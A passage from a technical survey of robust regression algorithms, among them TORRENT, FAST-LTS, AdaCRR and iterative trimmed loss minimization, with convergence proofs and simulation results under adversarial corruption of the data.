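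Bad fixed points often come from leverage, but they can arise without any planted inputs. In *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, Suggala and colleagues consider a model with a true slope of 0, normally distributed inputs and no ordinary noise. An oblivious adversary sets 80% of the responses to 1, and the algorithm keeps the 20% of points that fit best. They prove that TORRENT, the version by Bhatia and colleagues, can stay at a wrong starting slope forever, even with unlimited data.

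A line with the wrong, positive slope passes close to the corrupted points whose inputs happen to have the right size. The algorithm keeps those points, and they support a positive slope again in the next fit. Bhatia and colleagues' guarantees for TORRENT don't cover this case because they require a much smaller corrupted fraction.

### Random starts

FAST-LTS tries many starting models because the result depends on the starting model. It fits each one to a random subset just large enough to determine the coefficients, selects the h points closest to that model, and continues with concentration steps.

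Drawing h points directly would almost never give a clean start. If 20 of 100 points are corrupted, a random set of 75 has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁶ of containing none of them. For a small subset of k points, the chance is about (1 − ε)ᵏ. The chance that N independent draws all contain a corrupted point is (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)ᴺ. To keep this failure probability below δ, the number of draws must satisfy

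$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\big)}.$$

With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001, this gives about 100 draws for k = 10 and about 800,000 for k = 50. The method is therefore practical only for models with up to a few dozen coefficients, unless the corrupted fraction is very small.

In the five-point example, a single point determines the slope. Each of the four clean points gives a slope of 2. The poison gives a slope of 0, which the loop then moves to 0.25, so a random start succeeds four times out of five. The trimmed loss is 0 at a slope of 2 and 49.1 at 0.25, so the algorithm can distinguish the two results without knowing which point is the poison.

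After two concentration steps, many of the runs that will reach the best solution already have a much lower objective than the others. To save time, Alfons and colleagues therefore follow Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's advice and take two steps from each of 500 starts, then continue only with the 10 results that have the lowest objective. For large datasets, FAST-LTS also saves time by running the early steps on random parts of the data.

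A penalty on the coefficients allows much smaller starting subsets. Alfons and colleagues use the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and gives a unique answer for as few as three points. At ε = 0.2, a set of three is clean about half the time, so 17 draws are enough for δ = 0.00001. They applied this to cancer data with 59 samples and 22,283 inputs, where using more than 500 starts did not improve the predictions. But three points contain very little information about so many coefficients, so a clean start may still be a poor one.

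They also rescale the inputs in each round, using the averages and standard deviations of only the kept points. Rescaling once with all the data would let the corrupted points affect every later fit.

### How often the search fails

The formula gives the probability of drawing a clean subset, not the probability of finding the right model. In simulations for *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*, Salibian-Barrera and Yohai measured how often the search ended at the wrong model. Each dataset had 400 points and 36 coefficients, all truly zero. The clean inputs had a standard deviation of 1. They placed the other 10% of the points at an input of 100 and gave them responses on a line with a false slope. They compared three versions of the search, choosing the number of starts so that all three took about the same computing time. The table gives the share of 500 datasets in which each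 version ended near the false slope.

| False slope | No concentration steps, 5,200 starts | One step, 1,400 starts | Two steps, 900 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 91% | 64% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 71% | 21% | 42% |
| 1.6 | 46% | 3% | 9% |
| 1.8 | 23% | 0% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Concentration steps clearly help. For the same computing time, using more starts with one step each worked better than using fewer starts with two steps each. Outliers on steeper false lines did less damage because they were easier to recognize.

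The search probably did not cause the failures in the top row. With 10% contamination, the exact LTS estimate can be wrong by up to 1.02 in large samples, so the false line may have had the lowest trimmed loss. At a false slope of 1.4, large-sample theory favors the true model, yet the search with two steps still failed in 42% of the datasets. A random set of 36 points is clean 2.3% of the time, so the 900 draws included about 20 clean starts on average. But a model with 36 coefficients that passes exactly through 36 noisy points can be far from the truth, and the planted points may then be among those it fits best.

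Pitsoulis and Zioutas repeated some of these tests with their own method, which lowers the penalty for discarding points with extreme inputs. With a false slope of 1.0 and 36 coefficients, it reached the wrong solution in 44% of the datasets, compared with 100% for FAST-LTS. With 2 to 20 coefficients, it did so in at most 0.2% of the datasets, compared with 51% to 82% for FAST-LTS. These tests suited their method because the planted inputs were 100 standard deviations from the center and easy to spot without looking at the responses. Their method would help much less against the attackers that Jagielski and colleagues consider, who keep their inputs within the range of the real data.

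### Other remedies

A robust first fit can replace some of the random starts. With the poison at (10, 0), any initial slope between 0.57 and 2 leads to the correct answer, and the least-squares slope falls just outside this range. The median of the five ratios y/x is exactly 2, so it would be a perfect start. Models with several inputs have no such simple ratio, and their first fit must resist high-leverage points. Minimizing the sum of absolute residuals doesn't ensure this. If the poison is at (11, 0), that method gives a slope of 0, and the loop ends at a slope of 0.21.

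Suggala and colleagues change the selection rule instead. Their algorithm divides the absolute residuals into intervals of equal width and finds the lowest interval that contains few points. It keeps the points below this interval and discards those above it. Within the interval, it adds a small random number to the cutoff for each point. The number of discarded points can therefore change from round to round, and the randomness helps the algorithm leave bad fixed points. Their proof covers only oblivious adversaries who alter responses, and it assumes fresh data in every round. The method also needs a rough estimate of the noise level, which they admit is hard to obtain.

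Fully refitting a large model often takes too much compute, so an alternative is to take one or more gradient steps on the kept points and then select again. If each step uses all the kept points and is small enough, the trimmed loss still cannot rise, but the model only approaches a fixed point and may never reach it. Steps on random batches can temporarily raise the loss. In linear regression tests with 1,000 points and 100 coefficients, Shen and Sanghavi found that single gradient steps and full refits performed about equally well. Gradient steps do not remove bad fixed points, because at such a point the model already minimizes the loss on the kept points and the gradient is zero.

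Shen and Sanghavi prefer to train neural networks for a long time in each round, arguing that bad examples can mislead a single gradient step more easily than a whole training run. They also restart the network from random parameters in every round, so that it is less likely to get stuck at a bad solution. Restarting would not change the result of ordinary linear regression, because the kept points alone determine the refitted model. A neural network's result also depends on its starting parameters, and a network that has already memorized wrong labels may keep fitting them if training continues without a restart.

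A network retrained from scratch may fit the kept examples worse than the previous one did. The trimmed loss can then rise, and the proof that the loop stops no longer applies. Shen and Sanghavi run a fixed number of rounds instead. On their reduced set of handwritten digits with 40% systematic label errors, ordinary training reached 66.7% accuracy. One round of selection and retraining raised this to 74.3%, and five rounds raised it to 85.0%, while training on only the correctly labeled images gave 92.4%. With 30% random errors, selection did not improve on the 91.2% from ordinary training; one round gave 90.3% and five rounds gave 91.1%.

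## When hard thresholding recovers the true linear model

Trying many starting models makes the alternating loop less likely to end at a bad fixed point, but does not rule it out. Bhatia and colleagues found a condition on the inputs under which the loop reaches the true linear model, whatever values an adversary writes into the corrupted responses. The procedure was more than two centuries old, but as far as they knew, nobody had proved such a result for a finite number of points.

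### The model and the algorithm

The responses follow a true linear model θ*, except where the adversary has changed them:

$$y_i=x_i^\top\theta^*+b_i.$$

The corruption bᵢ is zero for at least (1 − ε)n of the points and can take any value for the others. There is no ordinary noise yet, and the inputs are uncorrupted. The adversary is adaptive and knows the true model.

The algorithm, TORRENT, begins with a least-squares fit to all the data and then repeatedly keeps the (1 − β)n points with the smallest residuals. It has three versions, which differ in how they update the model:

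- TORRENT-FC fits least squares to the kept points, which makes it the same as the concentration step in FAST-LTS.
- TORRENT-GD takes a single gradient step on the kept points.
- TORRENT-HYB takes gradient steps while the kept set is still changing a lot and switches to full refits once it has settled.

A gradient step takes less computation than a full refit. It also fits the current kept points less closely, which helps when the responses contain ordinary noise as well as corruption.

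### Two properties of the inputs

If a model differs from θ* by a vector d, its prediction for point i is off by xᵢᵀd. The proof needs to know how large these prediction errors can be, in total, on any group of points. For a share γ of the data, let λ_γ and Λ_γ be constants such that

$$\lambda_\gamma\lVert d\rVert^2\;\le\;\sum_{i\in S}(x_i^\top d)^2\;\le\;\Lambda_\gamma\lVert d\rVert^2$$

for every set S of γn points and every d. The best possible constants are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix Σxᵢxᵢᵀ over all such sets.

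Bhatia and colleagues call the lower bound subset strong convexity. When λ_γ is large, any γn points determine the model, because a wrong model must make large errors on them. They call the upper bound subset strong smoothness. When Λ_γ is small, no group of γn points has much leverage.

TORRENT needs a large λ₁₋β, so that every possible kept set determines the model well, and a small Λ_β, so that the corrupted points cannot shift the fit far. The bounds must cover every subset because the adversary sees the inputs before choosing which points to corrupt and can pick the worst group. With a single input variable and no intercept, Λ_β is the sum of the βn largest squared inputs, and λ₁₋β is the sum of the (1 − β)n smallest.

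### Why the corruption dies out

A corrupted point survives the selection step only if the model's current error hides its corruption, and that error comes only from corrupted points that survived the previous round. The proof shows that if no small group of points has too much leverage, less corruption stays hidden in each round than in the one before.

Let Sₜ be the set of points kept in round t, and measure the corruption still in it by

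$$B_t=\Big(\sum_{i\in S_t}b_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Least squares on Sₜ gives a model whose error depends only on this surviving corruption:

$$d=\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*=\Big(\sum_{i\in S_t}x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S_t}b_i\,x_i .$$

If Sₜ contains no corrupted points, the second sum is zero and the refitted model is exactly right. Otherwise, at most βn terms are nonzero, so the length of the second sum is at most √Λ_β · Bₜ. Multiplying by the inverse matrix divides this by at least λ₁₋β, so

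$$\lVert d\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt{\Lambda_\beta}}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}\,B_t .$$

The next step is to select the points again. Under the new model, point i has residual bᵢ − xᵢᵀd. The new kept set Sₜ₊₁ contains the (1 − β)n smallest residuals. Since β ≥ ε, there are at least that many clean points, so the total squared residual on Sₜ₊₁ is no larger than the total on the set C of all clean points:

$$\sum_{i\in S_{t+1}}(b_i-x_i^\top d)^2\;\le\;\sum_{i\in C}(x_i^\top d)^2 .$$

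Expanding the square and canceling the points that appear on both sides leaves

$$B_{t+1}^2\;\le\sum_{i\in C\setminus S_{t+1}}(x_i^\top d)^2\;+\;2\sum_{i\in S_{t+1}}b_i\,x_i^\top d .$$

The first sum covers the clean points that the algorithm wrongly discarded. There are at most βn of them, so the sum is at most Λ_β‖d‖². The second sum has at most βn nonzero terms, so it is at most √Λ_β · ‖d‖ · Bₜ₊₁. Writing q for the ratio Λ_β/λ₁₋β and inserting the bound on ‖d‖ gives

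$$B_{t+1}^2\le q^2B_t^2+2q\,B_t\,B_{t+1}.$$

This is a quadratic inequality in Bₜ₊₁, and its solution is

$$B_{t+1}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\,\Lambda_\beta}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}\;B_t .$$

If the factor in front of Bₜ is below 1, the surviving corruption and the model's error both shrink at least geometrically. For the factor to be below 1, Λ_β must be less than about 41% of λ₁₋β.

Recovery is exact after a finite number of rounds, because the surviving corruption Bₜ is either zero or at least as large as the smallest nonzero |bᵢ|. Once it falls below that value, it must be zero. The starting model does not matter, because the inequality holds for any kept set. At a fixed point, Bₜ₊₁ equals Bₜ, which is possible only if both are zero, so the condition rules out bad fixed points.

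For example, suppose a model has one coefficient and all 100 inputs are either 1 or −1. With β = 10%, Λ_β is 10 and λ₁₋β is 90, so the factor is 0.27, and each round removes at least 73% of the remaining corruption. Increasing β makes Λ_β larger and λ₁₋β smaller, and the factor reaches 1 at β of about 29%. No other inputs allow a higher value, because the ratio Λ_β/λ₁₋β is always at least β/(1 − β), so the proof never reaches the theoretical limit of one half. Setting β far above ε can also violate the condition, even when very few points are corrupted.

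### The five-point example

The five-point data from the previous section show how strict the condition is. The clean inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and β is one fifth. With the poison at x = 5, Λ_β is 5² = 25 and λ₁₋β is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, so the factor is about 2.0. With the poison at x = 10, Λ_β is 100 and the factor is about 8.0.

The loop failed at x = 10 but succeeded at x = 5, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition could not have held at x = 5, because a slope of 0.72 is a bad fixed point there. It fails wherever the fifth point lies, because the factor is never below 1.29, its value at x = 4. Yet the loop removes a poison at (x, 0) for any positive x below 7.5.

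The example also shows why the guarantee is of limited use against an attacker who can choose inputs as well as labels. The algebra does not depend on where the inputs came from, so the result holds whenever the condition does. But the attacker can break the condition by planting a single point with a very large input. This makes Λ_β arbitrarily large without raising λ₁₋β, which is a minimum over all subsets, including those that leave the planted point out.

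### Gaussian inputs

With several inputs, there are too many subsets to check one by one, so Bhatia and colleagues prove that random inputs satisfy the condition with high probability. If the inputs are Gaussian, ε ≤ β < 1/65, and n is at least some constant times (p + log(1/δ)), the factor is below 0.9 with probability at least 1 − δ. At a factor of 0.9, reducing the error bound tenfold takes about 22 rounds.

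A limit of 1/65, or about 1.5%, is far below the 20% poisoned share that studies of data poisoning often consider. The proof written out in the paper gives only 1/190, and sharper inequalities would raise this to 1/65, according to the paper. For very large samples, one can compute the ratio directly. If n is much larger than p and the inputs are standard normal, λ₁₋β/n approaches (1 − β) − 2qφ(q), where q is now the cutoff that a share β of normal values exceed in absolute value. This expression is also the efficiency of LTS. Λ_β/n approaches 1 minus this expression, and the factor stays below 1 up to β of about 5.4%. Sharper inequalities could therefore raise the limit by a few percentage points at most, and a higher limit would need a different argument.

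Correlated inputs, or inputs on very different scales, do not weaken the result for full refits. Least-squares predictions stay the same if one rescales or mixes the inputs, so the proof can first transform them to have equal variance in every direction. Gradient steps lack this property, so the theorem for TORRENT-GD requires the inputs to already vary by about the same amount in all directions, with λ₁₋β at least three quarters of Λ₁₋β. For non-Gaussian inputs with similarly light tails, some positive corrupted share is always tolerable, but its size depends on the distribution in a complicated way.

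TORRENT tolerated much more corruption in simulations than its theory guarantees. Bhatia and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs, picked the corrupted points at random, and added errors of up to five times the largest clean response. When the data also contained ordinary noise, the full-refit and hybrid versions had lower errors than a competing method based on absolute values at every corruption level up to 50%. With 50,000 coefficients and 40% corruption, the hybrid version was about 20 times faster than the competing method.

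A variant for models in which most coefficients are zero recovered the true model even when 70% of the responses were corrupted. The limit of one half still holds, because it applies to an adversary who makes the corrupted points fit a rival model. The errors here were chosen at random, so they did not fit one. Larger errors also made TORRENT more accurate because the corrupted points were easier to recognize. The gap between 1.5% and 50% therefore reflects both a loose proof and easy test data, and these experiments cannot show how much each contributes.

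### Ordinary noise and adaptive adversaries

Real responses also contain ordinary noise. Suppose each includes a random term with standard deviation σ. Clean points then have nonzero residuals even under the true model, and a corruption smaller than the noise does not stand out.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that TORRENT's error still falls geometrically, but only to a level of order σ. They also need a stricter condition, that Λ_β be less than one sixteenth of λ₁₋β. For Gaussian inputs and very large samples, this limits β to about 0.6%. The bound on the final error does not shrink as the data grow, or even as the corrupted share goes to zero, whereas least squares on clean data has error of order σ√(p/n), which goes to zero as n increases.

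No method can be consistent against an adaptive adversary who controls a fixed share of the responses. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* notes that such an adversary can always force an error of order εσ. A model with a single coefficient, the mean of the responses, is enough to show this. Suppose the noise is normal with σ = 1, and the adversary controls 5% of the responses:

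- If the true mean is 0, the adversary raises some of the low responses until the histogram lies halfway between the bell curves centered at 0 and 0.25.
- If the true mean is 0.25, it lowers some of the high responses until it gets the same histogram.

In both cases the adversary has to change only about 5% of the responses. No method can tell the two cases apart, however much data it has, so every method has an error of at least 0.125 in one of them. The gap between the two means is proportional to both ε and σ.

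When ε is small, an error of εσ is much smaller than one of order σ, so the lower bound does not settle whether TORRENT's error can be as large as its guarantee allows or whether a tighter guarantee could be proved.

### Consistency against an oblivious adversary

The histogram trick works only if the adversary can see which responses are low and which are high, and an oblivious adversary can't. Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, in *Consistent Robust Regression* (2017), give the example of a camera with a few dead pixels. The errors are systematic and can be large, but they don't depend on the scene.

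Their algorithm, CRR, corrects suspicious responses instead of discarding them. It keeps an estimate of the corruption in every response, starting from zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the estimated corruptions from the responses and fit least squares to all n points.
2. Compute the residuals of the original responses under this model.
3. Use the k largest residuals as the new corruption estimates and set all the others to zero.

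The guarantee applies only if k is at least twice the number of corrupted points. With Gaussian inputs, the error is then of order σ√(p/n), which matches least squares on clean data up to a constant factor. According to Suggala and colleagues, the proof requires the corrupted share to be below 1/100.

CRR and TORRENT have the same fixed points when TORRENT is run with β = k/n. Once CRR has converged, each corrected response lies exactly on the fitted model and no longer affects the fit. CRR's solution is therefore a least-squares fit to the other n − k points, which have the smallest residuals, as in TORRENT. This suggests that CRR's consistency comes mainly from the weaker adversary and a finer proof rather than from the correction step.

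Obliviousness helps because it makes the corruptions independent of the inputs. The error of least squares depends on the sum of the products bᵢxᵢ, which tend to cancel if the inputs also have mean zero. Ordinary least squares is then consistent, as long as the corruptions do not grow with n. A robust method is needed only because some corruptions may be very large. However, a method that discards points by their residuals can lose this advantage, because whether it keeps a corrupted point depends on that point's input.

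### How a fixed threshold gets stuck

Suggala and colleagues show how this happens in the example from the previous section, where the true slope is 0, the inputs are standard normal and 80% of the responses are 1. They look for a slope w and a residual cutoff τ such that the cutoff keeps exactly 20% of the points and least squares on those points gives w again. A slope of about 0.79 with a cutoff of about 0.354 satisfies both conditions.

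Under that slope, a clean point has a residual of size 0.79|x|, so the algorithm keeps it only if its input is between −0.45 and 0.45. These kept clean points make up about 7% of the data. A corrupted point has a residual of 1 − 0.79x, so the algorithm keeps it if its input is between 0.82 and 1.71, which adds about 13% of the data. Nearly two thirds of the kept points are therefore corrupted, and these all have positive inputs and a response of 1, so they pull the fitted slope above zero. The kept clean points barely reduce the slope because their inputs are near zero, which gives them little leverage.

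In a simulation with a million points, TORRENT ended at a wrong slope from several starting values. But in this example it reaches the correct slope from its standard start, the least-squares fit to all the data. With so much data, the least-squares slope is close to zero, and the clean points then have the smallest residuals.

### AdaCRR

Suggala and colleagues designed their algorithm, AdaCRR, to avoid such fixed points. It places a randomized cutoff in the lowest residual interval that contains few points. The intervals start wide and narrow as the model improves, but they stay wide enough that, with high probability, every clean point falls below the cutoff.

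If AdaCRR started at the bad slope of 0.79 with a million points, its first interval would be about 75 units wide, far wider than any residual, so it would keep every point. The corruptions are unrelated to the inputs, so their effects would largely cancel and the next slope would be close to zero. In later rounds, the intervals would become narrow enough to separate the clean responses from the corrupted ones.

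The general proof uses the same reasoning. For most of the points AdaCRR keeps, the decision to keep them depends only on the size of the corruption, which is independent of the inputs. The dependence that causes TORRENT to get stuck can arise only for points near the cutoff, and AdaCRR places the cutoff where few points lie. The random adjustment to each point's cutoff limits the effect of those points.

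With Gaussian inputs, the root-mean-square prediction error after enough rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p\log^2 n+\log^3 n}{n}},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with n. The error goes to zero as n increases, so the estimator is consistent. The price of heavy corruption is the factor 1/(1 − ε), which is 10 when 90% of the responses are corrupted. Someone who knew which points were clean and fitted only those would have an error about 3.2 times as large as with fully clean data.

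The proof allows any corrupted share up to 1 − c/log log n for some constant c. This limit approaches 1 very slowly, because log log n is only about 2.6 for a million points and 3.3 for a trillion. A different setting of the algorithm allows a share of 1 − c/log n, but with a somewhat larger error. d'Orsi and colleagues later improved on this with a Huber-loss estimator that is consistent with a nearly linear number of samples, even when the clean share shrinks polynomially rather than logarithmically. Trimming therefore provably tolerates no more corruption than the Huber loss when an oblivious adversary changes only the responses, but it can be faster. In experiments by Suggala and colleagues, AdaCRR was up to 100 times faster than Huber regression.

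AdaCRR can also handle noise with extremely heavy tails by treating the largest noise values as corruptions. Its error is almost as small for Cauchy noise, which has no mean or finite variance, as for normal noise.

The oblivious model fits broken sensors and heavy-tailed noise well. Suggala and colleagues also list click fraud and fake ratings as applications. These are less convincing, because a fraudster usually knows which product a fake rating is for, so the corruption depends on the input.

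### Error rates when whole points are corrupted

TORRENT, CRR and AdaCRR all assume that the inputs are intact. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025) drops this assumption. Its adversary sees all the data and can replace any share ε of the points, including their inputs.

They first filter out points with extreme inputs, without looking at the responses, and then apply a classical estimator to the rest. They prove that the remaining inputs satisfy subset conditions like those above, so the existing convergence proof for TORRENT still applies. Filtering also makes the Huber loss usable again, because extreme inputs caused its breakdown point of 1/n.

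The table shows how much error remains in very large samples. The last column gives each rate's value at ε = 1%, leaving out unknown constants.

| Estimator after filtering | Main assumption | Remaining error | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss | Gaussian inputs | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.02σ |
| Huber loss | inputs with bounded fourth moments | σε^(3/4) | 0.03σ |
| Huber loss | the same, but covariance known only roughly | σ√ε | 0.10σ |
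| LTS | noise with bounded fourth moments | σε^(1/4) | 0.32σ |
| Least absolute deviations | noise with average size κ | κ | κ |

Every method except the one in the third row requires the covariance of the clean inputs, meaning how much they vary and how they are correlated. Every row except the last also assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs. With Gaussian inputs, the Huber loss comes within a factor of √log(1/ε) of the lower bound εσ. The guarantee for LTS is much weaker, and the one for least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, does not improve as ε falls. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that LTS performs worse. Pensia and colleagues show that a further correction step brings both estimators close to the optimal rate, and they suggest using LTS as a fast starting point for the Huber fit.

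The requirement to know the covariance is hard to avoid. According to a lower bound cited in the paper, a broad class of efficient algorithms needs on the order of p² samples to get the error below √ε when the covariance is unknown. With p = 1,000 coefficients, that is on the order of a million samples.

### A smooth alternative to discarding points

The Huber loss has a weakness even when all the inputs are clean. Every large outlier pulls on the fit with the same limited force, however far away it is. If most outliers lie on the same side of the model, they leave a bias. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, study the Welsch loss, which avoids this:

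$$\ell_\tau(r)=\frac1\tau\Big(1-e^{-\tau r^2/2}\Big).$$

The Welsch loss is close to half the squared residual when the residual is small, and it levels off when the residual is large, so distant points have almost no influence. In effect, it gives each point a weight of exp(−τr²/2), which is about 1% when the residual r is 3/√τ, whereas hard thresholding gives each point a weight of either 0 or 1. The user has to choose the scale τ instead of the number of points to discard.

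Their adversary sees all the data and the true model but changes only the responses. For light-tailed noise with variance 1, they prove an error of order √(p/n) + ε, up to a logarithmic factor. This nearly matches the lower bound, so an adaptive adversary who changes only responses can do little more damage than the histogram trick allows. If the noise is only assumed to have finite variance, the second term becomes √ε. When the outliers are large enough, the bias disappears.

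Like the trimmed sum, the Welsch objective has local minima, but Hammouda and colleagues prove that it is convex within a fixed distance of the true model if n is large enough compared with both the number of corrupted points and p. The Huber and least-absolute-deviation estimates, which come from convex problems, fall within this region, so either can be the starting model for a Welsch fit, which almost ignores the outliers. A trimming method could also start from a convex fit, but the proof covers only the Welsch loss.

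### Time series

All of these guarantees assume that the clean points are independent, which is not true of a time series. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies systems in which each state is a linear function of the previous state plus noise. A single corrupted observation spoils two residuals, first as the response and then as the input for the next time step. The trimmed objective therefore counts a residual only if both of its observations are in the kept set.

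With this change, sorting the residuals no longer finds the best subset for a given model. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi replace the keep-or-discard choices with continuous weights, solve for the weights, round them to 0 or 1, and refit the model. They tested four versions on simulated systems with 50 variables and up to 800 time steps. When very large random errors corrupted 10% of the observations, one of the trimming methods had the lowest error of all the estimators compared.

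They do not prove that the alternating procedure finds the true system, and they note that its result depends on the starting model. Their error bound covers a different estimator, which first discards every pair of consecutive observations that contains an extreme value and then penalizes the estimated corruptions in the rest. The bound assumes that the adversary chooses which time points to corrupt without seeing the data, although it can then write any values there. The corruption term in this bound is of order √ε, and they expect that a better proof would reduce it to order ε, as for independent data.

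## Guarantees for iterative trimmed loss minimization

TORRENT's guarantee covers only linear regression and leaves an error of order σ when the responses are noisy. Shen and Sanghavi analyzed the same loop for more models and several kinds of corruption. Their version, iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM), works with any loss and any training procedure. In each round, it keeps the (1 − β)n points with the smallest losses and updates the model on them, usually by stochastic gradient descent. In linear regression, enough small steps amount to a full refit, so ITLM becomes TORRENT-FC.

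### The model behind the theory

The analysis assumes a generalized linear model, which passes a linear prediction through a known link function ω. Corruption replaces the model's output with some other value rᵢ:

$$y_i=\omega(x_i^\top\theta^*)+e_i\;\;\text{(clean)},\qquad y_i=r_i+e_i\;\;\text{(corrupted)}.$$

The noise eᵢ is light-tailed with scale σ, and the loss is the squared residual. If ω is the identity function, the model is linear regression. The vector xᵢ can be the output of a fixed transformation, such as all the layers of a trained neural network except the last. The corruption affects only the responses.

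The inputs must also be regular, meaning that for every share γ above some minimum, the constants λ_γ and Λ_γ from the previous section are both of order n once n exceeds a multiple of p log p. Gaussian inputs meet this condition with high probability.

### One round of the algorithm

Let Sₜ be the set of kept points, and let μₜ be the share of the whole dataset that is corrupted but still in Sₜ. In the linear case, a full refit gives

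$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*=\Big(\sum_{i\in S_t}x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{\text{corrupted, kept}}(y_i-x_i^\top\theta^*)\,x_i+\sum_{\text{clean, kept}}e_i\,x_i\Big).$$

The distance of a corrupted response from the true model has two parts, its residual under the current model and the gap between the current and true models:

$$y_i-x_i^\top\theta^*=(y_i-x_i^\top\theta_t)+x_i^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

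Bounding each part separately gives Shen and Sanghavi's lemma for a single round:

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\Lambda_{\mu_t}}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert+\frac{\sqrt2\,R_t}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}+\frac{c\,\xi\,\sigma}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}.$$

- The first term multiplies the current error by a factor that depends on how many corrupted points are still in the kept set. With none left, the factor is zero.
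- In the second term, Rₜ is the length of the sum of (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθₜ)xᵢ over the corrupted points in the kept set. It measures how hard these points pull the model away from where it is now.
- The third term comes from the ordinary noise, with ξ² = log n · Σ‖xᵢ‖². It is of order σ√(p log n/n), so it goes to zero as the data grow.

The selection step limits Rₜ, much as in the proof for TORRENT. If β is larger than ε, every corrupted point the step keeps has a residual no larger than that of some discarded clean point, and the clean point's residual comes only from noise and the current model's error.

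### Arbitrary and random corruption

Inserting this limit on Rₜ gives the main theorem. If β is larger than ε, the clean share is above some constant, and n is at least a multiple of p log p, then with high probability

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert\le\kappa_t\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert+c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma+\frac{c_2\,\xi}{n}\,\sigma,\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\Lambda_{\mu_t}}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}.$$

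For arbitrary corrupted responses, κₜ is at most one half, so without noise, ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold. Shen and Sanghavi do not say how large ε can be. For Gaussian inputs, very large samples and β only slightly above ε, the formula keeps κₜ below one half for ε up to about 2%. ITLM's guarantee against an adversary who can choose any response is therefore about as narrow as TORRENT's.

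The result is much stronger when the corrupted responses are random and unrelated to the inputs. As the model improves, the residuals of the clean points shrink and the cutoff falls with them, while the residuals of the corrupted points stay large. Suppose 30% of the points are corrupted, the algorithm discards 35%, and the corrupted residuals have a standard deviation of 1. If the clean residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1, the corrupted points that the algorithm keeps make up 3.7% of the data. If the clean standard deviation falls to 0.01, they make up 0.4%.

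In this case κₜ is at most proportional to √(‖θₜ − θ*‖² + σ²), apart from a term of order log n/n. When the noise is negligible, the next error is at most proportional to the square of the current one. If the constant of proportionality were 1, an error of 0.1 would fall to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. In simulations with noise levels from 0.01 to 0.2, the error fell faster than geometrically until it reached the noise level.

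For nonlinear link functions, Shen and Sanghavi analyze one full gradient step of size η per round. Their analysis requires the slope of the link function ω to stay between two positive constants a and b, and the factor multiplying the error becomes 1 − c₁η(a² − κₜb²). The error shrinks only if κₜ is below (a/b)². For the function they tested, with slope 1 below zero and 1.2 above it, this limit is about 0.69. With slopes of 0.1 and 1, it would be 0.01. The theorem does not cover the logistic function, the usual choice for yes-or-no responses, because its slope approaches zero at both ends.

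### Mixtures of linear models

The corrupted points may also follow a linear model of their own. This happens when the data come from two populations, or when an attacker uses the rival-model trick that defeats every method at ε = 50%. Shen and Sanghavi treat all the component models alike and ask which one the loop finds. The inputs are Gaussian, and the algorithm must keep fewer points than the chosen component j contains. The factor κₜ is then at most a constant times

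$$\frac{\sqrt{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{(j)}\rVert^2+\sigma^2}}{\min_{k\ne j}\sqrt{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{(k)}\rVert^2+\sigma^2}},$$

again apart from a term of order log n/n. This ratio is small only if the current model is much closer to component j than to any other, so the starting model decides which component the loop finds. Suppose 60% of the points follow one model and 40% another, with the same distribution of inputs. In large samples, the least-squares fit to all the data lies 40% of the way from the first model to the second, so without noise the ratio is 0.67. Whether this is small enough depends on the unknown constant. With equal shares the ratio is 1, and nothing favors either component.

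Shen and Sanghavi (2019) studied this problem further in *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, where some responses are also corrupted and there is no ordinary noise. From a good starting point, the loop converges geometrically to the nearest component. The number of points it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of components times p, whereas earlier methods could need a number exponential in the number of components.

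To find all the components without a good starting point, the method first estimates the subspace that contains the true coefficient vectors, then runs the loop from many starting models within it. The number of starts grows exponentially with the number of components, so this is practical only when there are few components. The smallest component can become impossible to recover once there are as many corrupted points as clean points in that component.

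### Why the error does not go to zero

The term c₁√κₜσ does not shrink as n grows, so the theorem does not show that ITLM is consistent, and simulations confirmed that it isn't. Shen and Sanghavi simulated linear regression with 100 coefficients, Gaussian inputs and a true coefficient vector of norm 1. They used 1,000 points except when varying the sample size, and averaged each result over 100 runs. They drew the corrupted responses from the same distribution as the clean ones, so a corrupted response could not be identified from its value alone.

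With σ = 1, ITLM's error stopped falling as the sample grew, while a fit to only the clean points kept improving. With σ = 0.1, the two were almost equally accurate up to 25,000 points.

This happens because some corrupted points pass the selection. Corrupted responses are centered on zero whatever the input, so where the true model predicts 2, a corrupted response of 1.5 is more common than one of 2.5. The corrupted points that pass therefore lie below the true model on average where it predicts 2, and above it where it predicts −2, which pulls the coefficients toward zero. More data of the same kind does not weaken this pull, but less noise does, because it narrows the range of residuals that pass the selection.

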